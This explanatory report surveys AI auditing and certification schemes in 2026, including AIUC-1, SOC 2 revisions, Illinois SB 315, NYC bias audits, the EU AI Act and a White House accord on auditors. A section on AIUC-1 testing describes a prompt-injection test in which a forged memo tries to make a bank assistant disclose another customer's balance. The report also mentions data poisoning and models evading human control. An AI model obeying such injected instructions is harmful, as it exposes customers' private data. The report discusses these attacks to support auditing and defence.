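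The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) updated its AI Auditing Framework in 2024. The framework follows the IIA's Three Lines Model and suggests what internal auditors should ask the board, the managers who run AI systems and the specialists who oversee them. It is advisory, but the IIA also has mandatory Global Internal Audit Standards, which cover how internal auditors work and require an outside assessment of every internal audit function at least once every five years. The assessor examines the quality of the auditors' work but does not set a limit for the AI they audit.

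ISACA offers an AI audit toolkit with controls and ways to test them, and guidance on applying COBIT to AI. In 2025 it launched Advanced in AI Audit, a qualification for people who already hold an audit qualification such as CISA. The new qualification is a reason to trust an auditor's knowledge, but it has no bearing on how strict the criteria in a particular audit are.

COSO is a joint body of five US-based accounting and audit associations, including the AICPA and the IIA. Many US companies use its internal control framework for financial reporting, and the AICPA built the common criteria of SOC 2 around that framework's 17 principles. In 2021 COSO published a paper that applies its separate enterprise risk management framework to AI. The paper is useful for fitting AI into a company's existing risk management, for example by making sure that somebody owns each risk, but an auditor would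 need something more specific to decide whether an AI system is good enough.

### AIUC-1: testing the agent itself

An assessment against the AIUC-1 standard includes attacks on the product. The company behind the standard, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Fortune (2025) described the company's goal as building insurance, audit and certification for AI agents. Agents are AI systems that produce text and also take actions, such as issuing a refund or changing a customer's address.

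AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. According to Zeltser, the controls map to two catalogues of known dangers: MITRE ATLAS and a top-ten list for agents from the software security group OWASP.

CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* gives examples of the controls. A company has to keep logs of what its AI system does and tell users when they are dealing with an AI. It also has to "implement or document guardrails" against the use of its system for cyberattacks. The "or" suggests that a company may be able to meet this last requirement with paperwork. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society domains, and advises buyers to check which tests the assessors ran in those domains.

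A company seeking certification first decides which agents to assess. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, because they decide a lot on their own, have access to sensitive data or could do serious damage if they failed. AIUC's staff then compare the company's policies, safeguards and testing procedures with the standard and help it close the gaps. The whole process takes most companies four to eight weeks. CompliancePoint estimates five to ten weeks for companies that already have AI governance in place.

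The technical tests resemble a red-team exercise. At the bank, a tester might paste into the chat a forged internal memo containing instructions for the assistant to reveal another customer's balance. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the AI system reads. The tester records whether the assistant follows the instructions, then tries again with different wording. Because a language model can respond differently to identical messages, a careful tester also repeats each attempt several times.

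The number of tests can be large. When Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, announced its certificate, it mentioned thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents.

### Why the tests recur every quarter

The company undergoes an audit of its controls once a year and technical tests at least once a quarter. A test of conventional software can remain valid for years if nobody changes the program, but an agent rarely stays unchanged for that long. Its developer may switch to a newer model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to another database, and any of these changes can undo a safeguard that worked in the last test.

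Quarterly testing limits how long such a failure can go unnoticed, but if the bank switched models the day after a retest, customers could still use the new version for almost three months before the next test. A sensible buyer would therefore ask whether the supplier also tests after every major change.

Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer should ask for the evidence from the latest quarterly retest. The buyer should also compare the certified versions of the model and tools with those in the agent on sale today, because a certificate for last year's versions is weak evidence about the current agent.

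### KPMG's certificate

On 27 August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that its US firm was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to achieve AIUC-1 certification. The certificate covers aIQ Capture, an agentic platform KPMG developed. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests, which covered such problems as prompt injections, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), unsafe content and conversations about high-risk subjects.

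The announcement gives neither the number of failures nor the maximum AIUC would have accepted, so the figure of 900 shows only how much testing was done. The number of tests in each category also matters. If 100 of the tests had been prompt injections and the platform had resisted them all, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of similar attacks would succeed. With only 20 such tests, that upper limit would rise to almost 14%.

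Even this calculation assumes that the tests were a random sample of the relevant attacks, which adversarial tests seldom are. Testers choose scenarios they expect to cause failures, and real attackers invent new ones, so the failure rate in a test can be higher or lower than the rate in everyday use.

The certificate would also not answer the bank's own question, because none of the kinds of test that KPMG lists measures how often an assistant hands a conversation to a human, or whether it does so equally well in Spanish and English. An assistant could resist every attack and still fail to hand a worried customer to a human. If the bank sought AIUC-1 certification, it would have to ask for a test of these handoffs separately or have another auditor do it.

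### Who certifies and who audits

AIUC runs the technical tests in an assessment and issues the certificate. An outside firm collects evidence on the assessed company's policies and controls and writes the audit report. BSI, one such firm, calls its part the Operational Controls Audit.

Zeltser names Schellman as the first auditor AIUC accredited. Schellman is a CPA firm that also issues SOC reports and ISO certificates, so an AI company could buy several kinds of assurance from one firm. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation for AIUC-1 in November.

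Accreditation provides weaker assurance for AIUC-1 than in the ISO system. National accreditation bodies check BSI's work when it audits a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but BSI's authority to audit against AIUC-1 comes from AIUC, which wrote the standard and has a commercial interest in its success. BSI may be just as careful in its AIUC-1 audits, but customers have less outside evidence of that.

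AIUC also sells insurance for the agents it certifies. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. He also cites the critic Zack Korman, who sees conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage.

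The founders have a point, because few certifiers lose money when they are wrong. How much the insurance helps depends on how many certified companies buy it and what the policies cover. An insurer has no direct financial reason to care about harm that never leads to a claim. For example, a customer who gives up on the bank's assistant and reports the stolen card a day later may lose money without suing anyone.

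Another problem is that AIUC's staff help a company prepare by closing gaps, and AIUC then decides whether the company passes. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certification bodies from offering consultancy on management systems, since they would end up judging their own advice. The outside auditor offers some protection, but only for its part of the assessment.

The company also has a lot of influence over the audit's scope. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides which of its products count as agents, which one to certify, and with which tools and data. A bank with a harmless agent that answers questions about opening hours and a risky one that handles payments could certify only the first and put the trustmark on its website. The company also chooses its auditor, as it does for SOC 2, and an auditor who wants repeat business may be tempted to be lenient.

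The tests are still useful, because an agent that has withstood several hundred attacks by a competent tester is probably safer than one that nobody has attacked. The bank should treat the report as evidence about the tested agent, and check that the product it intends to buy has the same agent, tools and data.

### How much weight the endorsements carry

According to KPMG, which said it would join, more than 250 security leaders from large companies belong to a consortium that helps shape AIUC's standard. Schellman had earlier put the number at more than 60. Buyers of AI agents therefore have influence over the criteria, which should help make the criteria relevant. The consortium also includes at least one company that AIUC has certified, and certified companies benefit if the certificate is well regarded.

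In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, began letting companies show an AIUC-1 trustmark in its public STAR registry. A company must already be in the registry and have an AIUC-1 certificate. The alliance is also one of the standard's technical contributors, along with people from Stanford, MIT and MITRE. Its recognition makes the certificate easier to find but is not a separate check of AIUC's work.

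### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance published its own standard, the AI Controls Matrix, in July 2025. It has 243 control objectives in 18 domains. It grew out of the alliance's older matrix for cloud services and adds subjects such as model security. Its detail makes it a good source of controls for a company that has found a risk and doesn't know what to do about it.

The matrix also separates the duties of the companies in an AI supply chain. In the bank's case, one company runs the data centre, another trains the model and the bank builds the assistant. Each may assume that another is responsible for encrypting the conversation logs. An auditor can use the matrix to look for such gaps before somebody steals the logs.

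An objective still doesn't set a pass mark. The bank could have a control for monitoring its assistant's output and find that the output is poor. The auditor would then have to ask what the bank does about poor output, and the bank would again have to say what level of quality is unacceptable.

Suppliers can assess themselves with a questionnaire and publish the answers in the STAR registry. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which involve an outside certifier. The bank should therefore check whether a supplier's entry includes a certificate or only a questionnaire. A questionnaire can be honest and useful, but it is the supplier's own description of its controls.

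### IEEE and ForHumanity

The engineers' association IEEE runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd for the ethics of AI systems. Its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. How closely assessors examine a system depends on how the organisation uses it. IEEE owns the criteria and authorises the assessors, so the programme lacks the outside supervision that national accreditation bodies give to ISO certifiers.

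Of the standards IEEE publishes outside this programme, IEEE 7001, from 2021, is the most interesting for an auditor because it comes close to a measurable scale. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. At a low level, users might get a manual, while higher levels require the system to explain its behaviour to them. Two auditors should be able to agree on roughly which level a system has reached. The standard doesn't set the level a bank's assistant needs, so an organisation has to choose one before the audit.

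ForHumanity, a non-profit that relies heavily on volunteers, has written audit criteria for several laws, including the EU's data protection regulation and AI Act. Auditors must mark each criterion as either met or not met. ForHumanity trains and certifies the auditors. It also bars firms from auditing clients they have prepared for the audit, a separation that AIUC's process lacks.

Binary criteria make an auditor's job easier and leave less room for negotiation, but they don't necessarily set a level of performance. A company with a heavily biased system could still meet a criterion such as "the company has tested its system for bias and recorded the results." The bank's criterion of a 90% hand-over rate is also binary, and it does set a level of performance, but someone had to choose that level.

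Passing an audit based on a law also doesn't bind courts or regulators. Passing a ForHumanity audit for the AI Act is evidence that a company has thought hard about the law, but a court or regulator may interpret the same article differently.

### The European standards

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, describes companies' duties in broad terms. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical details. Their joint committee is working on standards for risk management, data quality and governance, bias, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management.

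The work has continued well past the Commission's first deadline of April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC released the first of the main drafts, prEN 18286 on quality management systems, for public comment. That month they also adopted special measures to speed up the rest, aiming to have the main standards available in the last quarter of 2026.

Even after publication, these standards have full legal effect only once the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. An auditor using one of these standards should therefore check the Official Journal for the citation, and be careful with any supplier that claims to comply with a "harmonised standard" on the basis of a draft.

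ISO/IEC 42001 cannot replace a standard written for the EU AI Act, because it lets an organisation weigh AI risks in light of its own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a bank could reasonably decide under ISO/IEC 42001 that the cost of a few wrongly refused loans is tolerable, but the Act is concerned with the effect on the people who were refused. This is one reason CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate quality management standard.

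The European standards will probably give auditors more guidance on how to test AI systems than on what score is good enough. The standards have to cover both software that ranks job applicants and AI that assesses loan applications, and a single maximum error rate would make little sense for both. Later standards for one industry or one use could set such limits.

### What the AICPA did in autumn 2026

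The AICPA took four actions on AI or SOC 2 in October and November 2026, so claims from August or earlier that it had not acted on AI are out of date.

The first was a practice aid for auditors of financial statements. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) explains that one part covers companies that use AI in their financial reporting and the other covers audit firms that use AI in their own work. Auditors should find out early how far a client relies on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the business. They should also distinguish AI from standard automation, since the difference may affect the risks. Because the aid concerns the accuracy of the accounts, it would help the bank's financial auditors if an AI tool estimated loan losses, but it would not help an auditor of the customer assistant.

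On 19 October, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint product for AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The product is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense in principle. SOC 2 covers the supplier's general controls, such as who can change the software, and AIUC-1 adds tests of how the agent behaves. Showing that an agent resists prompt injection gives little assurance if any employee can switch off its safeguards. One combined examination might also save the bank from sending each supplier two separate sets of questions.

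The name "assurance certification" may cause confusion. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners use it for their product, although the AICPA's vice president insists that SOC 2 is not a certification. A CPA's SOC 2 opinion is subject to peer review, while AIUC issues the AIUC-1 certificate under its own rules. A customer who receives a combined report should find out which conclusions the CPA's opinion covers and which rest on AIUC's tests alone.

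The partners also call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Whether it is independent depends on how they handle AIUC's insurance business and the help AIUC gives companies preparing for certification. The pilot would be a good time to settle both issues.

### The draft changes to SOC 2

In late October, the AICPA published its draft of new Trust Services Criteria. According to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, it would merge overlapping criteria, delete unnecessary ones and add requirements where the AICPA sees a need for more attention. It also contains new points of focus on seven AI subjects:

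- AI governance
- the monitoring of models
- prompt manipulation
- data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that a model learns from
- the disclosure of AI-generated outputs
- the management of training data
- risks from automated decision-making

The new points of focus go well beyond what a SOC 2 auditor would look for today. For example, an auditor examining a company that supplies an AI assistant to banks would check, under the current criteria, who can change the assistant's software. The new points of focus give the same auditor an obvious reason to ask whether anyone would notice if the assistant's answers got worse, or if a customer got it to ignore its instructions.

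The auditor could not insist on all seven, though, because points of focus are only suggestions. Two AI suppliers could get unqualified opinions even if one tested for data poisoning and the other decided its existing controls were enough. The points of focus would still make the second supplier's decision harder to defend if the auditor asked for its reasons.

If the AICPA approves the new criteria after comments close on 15 January 2027, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier. Some customers may not see the results of a full-year type 2 report until early 2029. A bank that buys an AI service before then can ask the supplier to adopt the new criteria early, or question it directly about the seven subjects.

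O'Bannon reports that the AICPA also released its draft description criteria for comment in November. If the hosting company has started using an AI agent that sorts support requests and can open the bank's conversation logs, the bank should check whether the system description covers the agent, the data it can reach and the supplier of the underlying model.

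## Which laws and agreements require AI audits, and against what

Most published standards are voluntary. A few governments require some kind of formal check on AI, and in September 2026 six large AI companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors or evaluators. These rules differ most in their criteria. In Illinois, auditors will largely check a developer against its own written promises. New York City prescribes an exact formula but does not define a failing result.

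| Rule | What is audited | Against which criteria | By whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | A large AI developer's safety framework and disclosures | A list of subjects in the law, plus the developer's own framework | An independent third party with access to technical experts | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nothing | None | Nobody | The developer's framework and its own summaries of risks |
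| New York City Local Law 144 | Software that helps to choose people for jobs or promotions | A fixed formula without a pass mark | An independent auditor | A summary of the results |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk AI systems | The Act's requirements | Usually the provider itself, sometimes an outside body | Usually an entry in an EU database, but not the assessment |
| White House Accord | Controls over the most capable models | Each company's own controls | An "auditor or evaluator", with no stated qualifications | No known duty to publish |

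None of these rules would require the bank to have its customer assistant audited, but they could affect the bank in other ways. Illinois's rules may cover the developer of the model it rents. Its personnel department may use software to rank job applicants in New York. If the bank lends to people in the EU, its credit-scoring system will need an assessment there.

### What a frontier safety framework is

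A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published one before any law required it. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic training to make a biological weapon. It then describes how the developer will test for that ability, which test results would require safeguards, and which safeguards must be in place before the developer releases the model.

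State laws limit what they call a "frontier AI framework" to catastrophic risks. Illinois defines these as foreseeable risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A customer losing their savings because their bank's AI assistant ignored a fraud report is far outside this definition.

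### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says it goes significantly further than the California and New York laws because it requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the duty applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Because the first threshold measures computation rather than ability, a company that trained a very capable model efficiently could fall outside the law.

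The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first public reports may not appear until 2029.

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the law, which requires the developer to publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and avoid materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

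The statute does not require the audit to cover compliance with the whole law, although the law firm Cooley (2026) describes it that way. The audit does not automatically cover the duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours (Section 15) or the whistleblower protections (Section 20). An auditor could therefore give a clean report without checking whether the developer told the state about its last incident on time, unless the developer had promised to do so in its framework.

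### Auditing a developer against its own promises

Section 10 lists ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, and the developer must describe its approach to each in its framework. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for that approach, and the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities.

Suppose developer A promises to test every month during training whether its models help people make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that helps a novice more than a textbook would. Developer B promises to test once before release and apply "safeguards appropriate to the risk". Both promises address the subject. If A misses two of its monthly tests, its auditor may have to report a material deviation, while B gets a clean report because it never promised monthly tests. A reader who compared only the auditors' conclusions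 would think B was more careful.

The law even gives developers a reason to write like B, because a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. For any company large enough to be covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a bad report may matter more than the fine.

Companies also choose their own promises in SOC 2, but a customer can tell what a promise like "99.99% uptime" means. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" could mean almost anything, so an accountant who follows ISAE 3000 or the US attestation rules might have to refuse to judge whether a company kept it.

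There are some checks on vague frameworks. Anyone can read and compare them. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it can't quietly drop the monthly tests. The developer also has to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, which could make frameworks more alike if someone writes good standards. Even without such standards, the audit is useful because outsiders currently have little way of knowing whether A ran any of its tests.

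### Who may do the Illinois audit

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". "Generally accepted auditing standards" is the name US accountants give their rules for auditing financial statements, which contain nothing specific to dangerous abilities in AI models. The Illinois General Assembly didn't name a standard or choose between reasonable and limited assurance. An accounting firm would probably use the AICPA's attestation standards, while a group of AI researchers might follow the customs of their own field. The two could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have followed best practice.

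The auditor also needs "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or contracted with experts on the safety of frontier models, so an accounting firm that has worked with such experts could qualify. The law doesn't require auditors to have a licence or peer review, as SOC 2 does, or accreditation, as a good ISO certificate does.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the audit fee depend on the result. Nothing explicitly bans the auditor from selling the developer other services. A consultancy that earned $50 million a year installing the developer's models for clients would have an obvious reason to stay on good terms with the developer, but it is unclear whether that would count as a "financial interest".

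The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes a stricter rule that evaluators who work inside an AI company should have no other significant business with it. This rule would benefit specialist evaluators by excluding some large consultancies, but it is still sensible.

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. However, the developer may restrict note-taking, ban copying and require auditors to read the material on its premises. These restrictions are reasonable because a leaked test of biological-weapons knowledge could help someone make a weapon. But they also make the audit harder to check afterwards. Peer reviewers of SOC 2 work examine the auditor's files, which in this case might not contain the most important evidence.

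### What the Illinois audit report contains

The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements where appropriate. The law doesn't define "substantially". If a developer ran 47 of the 50 tests it had promised, one auditor might call that substantial compliance, while another might first check whether the three missing tests covered biological weapons.

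The auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. It must also cover the auditor's methods, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state also receives the redacted copy. Readers should first check whether that copy still includes the passages on methods and deviations, because a clean conclusion is hard to assess without them.

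A developer may be able to comply with a federal law or guidance document instead, but only if it requires independent audits and Illinois recognises it as equivalent.

### California and New York leave out the audit

Illinois's frontier AI law follows the same core template as California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws require large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. Of the three, only Illinois's law requires an audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms. An earlier version of the RAISE Act included an audit clause, but the final law does not.

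Developers will probably use one framework for all three states, since separate documents would be more work and any differences between them could be awkward. The Illinois audit report could then give people in California and New York some evidence of whether a developer follows the framework that also covers their states. Without the report, they would have only the developer's word, unless an incident, an employee or an official investigation revealed otherwise.

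### New York City's formula without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers that use this software must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use it, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains.

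The auditor doesn't have to decide what "bias" means, because the city prescribes a calculation:

> Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to the bank, and its software selects 300 of the women and 400 of the men for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The ratio for men is 1, because they have the highest rate. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

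Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Many people compare the result with 0.80, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. The website *Local Law 144 statistics*, for example, describes ratios below 0.80 as a sign of potential adverse impact. The bank's 0.75 is below that threshold, but the bank could publish 0.75, or even 0.40, and keep using the software without violating Local Law 144. A rejected applicant might still use the published ratio as evidence in a discrimination case under other laws.

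A fixed formula is useful because two auditors with the same data should get the same answer, but that answer can mislead when the groups are small. If only 20 women and 20 men had applied, the same rates would mean that the software selected 6 women and 8 men, and selecting two more women would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 1. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap.

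The formula also does not measure whether the software selects good candidates. Software that picked people at random from a large pool would score close to 1 for every group. The audit also does not have to cover discrimination by age or disability.

Auditors need other criteria even when they have a formula. Lam and colleagues, who have audited companies under this law, wrote their own criteria for checking how a company had tested its software. The auditor has to know, for example, whether the company left out applicants whose data made the results look worse.

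### How many employers comply

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and the city's rules apply only when the software strongly influences the decision. An employer that thinks its recruiters make the real decisions may conclude it doesn't need an audit. Outsiders can't tell this employer from one that is ignoring the law, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

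Nearly all the audits in the study reported impact ratios above 0.8. This could mean most of the software treats groups about equally, or that employers with worse results didn't publish them. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the published ratios may not be typical of all hiring software.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one possible violation. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Because the sample is small and the violations are only potential, the figures are better evidence about the department's checks than about employers in general.

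DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller concluded enforcement was "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews and problems handling complaints. The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists, so a regulator that waits for complaints will miss many of these violations and be unable to fine the employers, even though the law allows fines of up to $1,500 a day.

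The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city has promised improvements. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such software affects employees.

### The EU AI Act often lets companies assess themselves

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company puts a high-risk AI system on the market. High-risk systems include software that evaluates job applicants or people's creditworthiness, and AI that performs safety functions in products such as medical devices. Some researchers call this assessment an audit, but in many cases nobody outside the company takes part.

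The criteria are the Act's requirements on subjects such as risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For example, a system needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the details will have to come from European standards that are still in preparation.

A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system for EU customers does the conformity assessment itself. Under the EU AI Act, it has to check its quality management system, compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirm that it developed and monitors the system as documented. The assessment can be thorough, but the people who do it work for the same company as the people who want to launch the system.

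The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces. The provider needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied the relevant European standards or the Commission's specifications. For medical devices and other regulated products, the AI requirements become part of the product's existing assessment, which often already involves a notified body.

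After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and usually registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand the test results and technical documentation, but the provider doesn't have to publish them, so a customer who wants to know the error rate of a credit-scoring system will have to ask.

The bank has more time than it expected because an amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If a supplier claims in late 2026 that its hiring software has passed an AI Act assessment, the bank should ask who did the assessment.

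The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind the bank's assistant. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them and try to make them fail, but the Act doesn't require an annual outside audit like the one in Illinois.

According to Cooley, Vietnam requires high-risk AI systems to undergo audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes.

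### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
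2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on the findings.

The structure resembles the Three Lines Model with an outside auditor added. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord refers only vaguely to possible future laws.

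On 3 December, the companies and the government agreed on the first deadlines. The companies will hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

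The companies have to hire the auditor a month before their standards are due, but under ISAE 3000, an auditor must confirm that suitable criteria exist before accepting the job. The companies could solve this by finishing their standards early or by hiring the auditor for planning work first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditor also has no deadline for finishing.

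In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) criticises the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, and stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring it more business. The gap is still real, because a company could, for example, hire the firm that designed its controls to assess whether they work.

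So far, the companies have had to fill this gap themselves. Anthropic has given a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

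Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so readers of its findings would want to know how much of that work involves Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators inside AI companies may see or how they should report it. METR's promise to publish is valuable because under the accord's four layers, as Mascellino describes them, the auditor's findings go to the board, not the public.

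## What AI auditing still lacks compared with IT auditing

The bank's auditors can check who is able to change the assistant's software with the same tests they would use on any other program. Auditing what the assistant tells customers would be harder. Every feature of a mature audit regime exists in some form for AI, but most cover only part of the field or are optional.

| Feature | Established IT audits | AI audits in December 2026 |
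|---|---|---|
| Agreed criteria | Yes | For managing AI, but seldom for how an AI system behaves |
| Agreed measurements | Mostly | For some narrow tasks |
| Pass marks | Usually the company's own promises | Also the company's own, and often too vague to test |
| Rules for the auditor's work | Yes | General assurance rules apply, but they don't explain how to test a model |
| Qualifications | Required for SOC 2 reports and accredited certificates | Available, but seldom required |
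| Outside quality review | Yes, though under strain | Only if the auditor's profession or scheme has one |
| Standard report | Yes for SOC 2 | No common form |

### Criteria, measurements and pass marks

Researchers have proposed many criteria for AI audits but have not settled on a common set. In an August 2026 review of 58 documents, Davis and colleagues counted more than 28 approaches to auditing 33 qualities, from technical performance to trust. The average document covered seven qualities, and one covered 18. Fewer than 5% of the documents cited an established standard or certification. About two-thirds were concepts or proposals, so many of the approaches may have had little use outside the papers that introduced them.

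These figures describe research better than commercial practice. The reviewers searched mainly academic databases, looked only for audits of how a system's parts work together, and left out ISO and IEEE standards. A certifier who works to ISO/IEC 42001 does have one agreed set of criteria, but it covers the organisation's management, not the assistant's answers.

There was even less agreement a few years ago. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) surveyed 152 people in and around AI auditing, 56 of whom had worked on an audit. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. An internal audit lead at a social media company said there were "literally no standards". The survey predates ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, so the 7% is of historical interest only.

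The lack of agreed measurements is a bigger problem than the lack of agreed criteria. Two hosting companies may promise different amounts of uptime, but both can measure it in minutes. "Robustness", the ability to cope with unusual or hostile input, has no such unit. One auditor might count how many attacks succeed, while another counts how many misspelled messages an AI assistant misunderstands. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists standard metrics, including some for the quality of training data, among the things auditors still need. The book chapter reviews other people's research, such as interviews with 35 auditors who had many tools but found them insufficient for holding anyone to account.

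Governments have made some progress since then. In July, a network of public institutes from nine countries and the EU completed its first guidance on evaluating AI, according to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared guidance should make two evaluators more likely to get similar results. Formal standards will take longer. In October, the AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that the practices it is developing with industry "could later inform formal technical standards".

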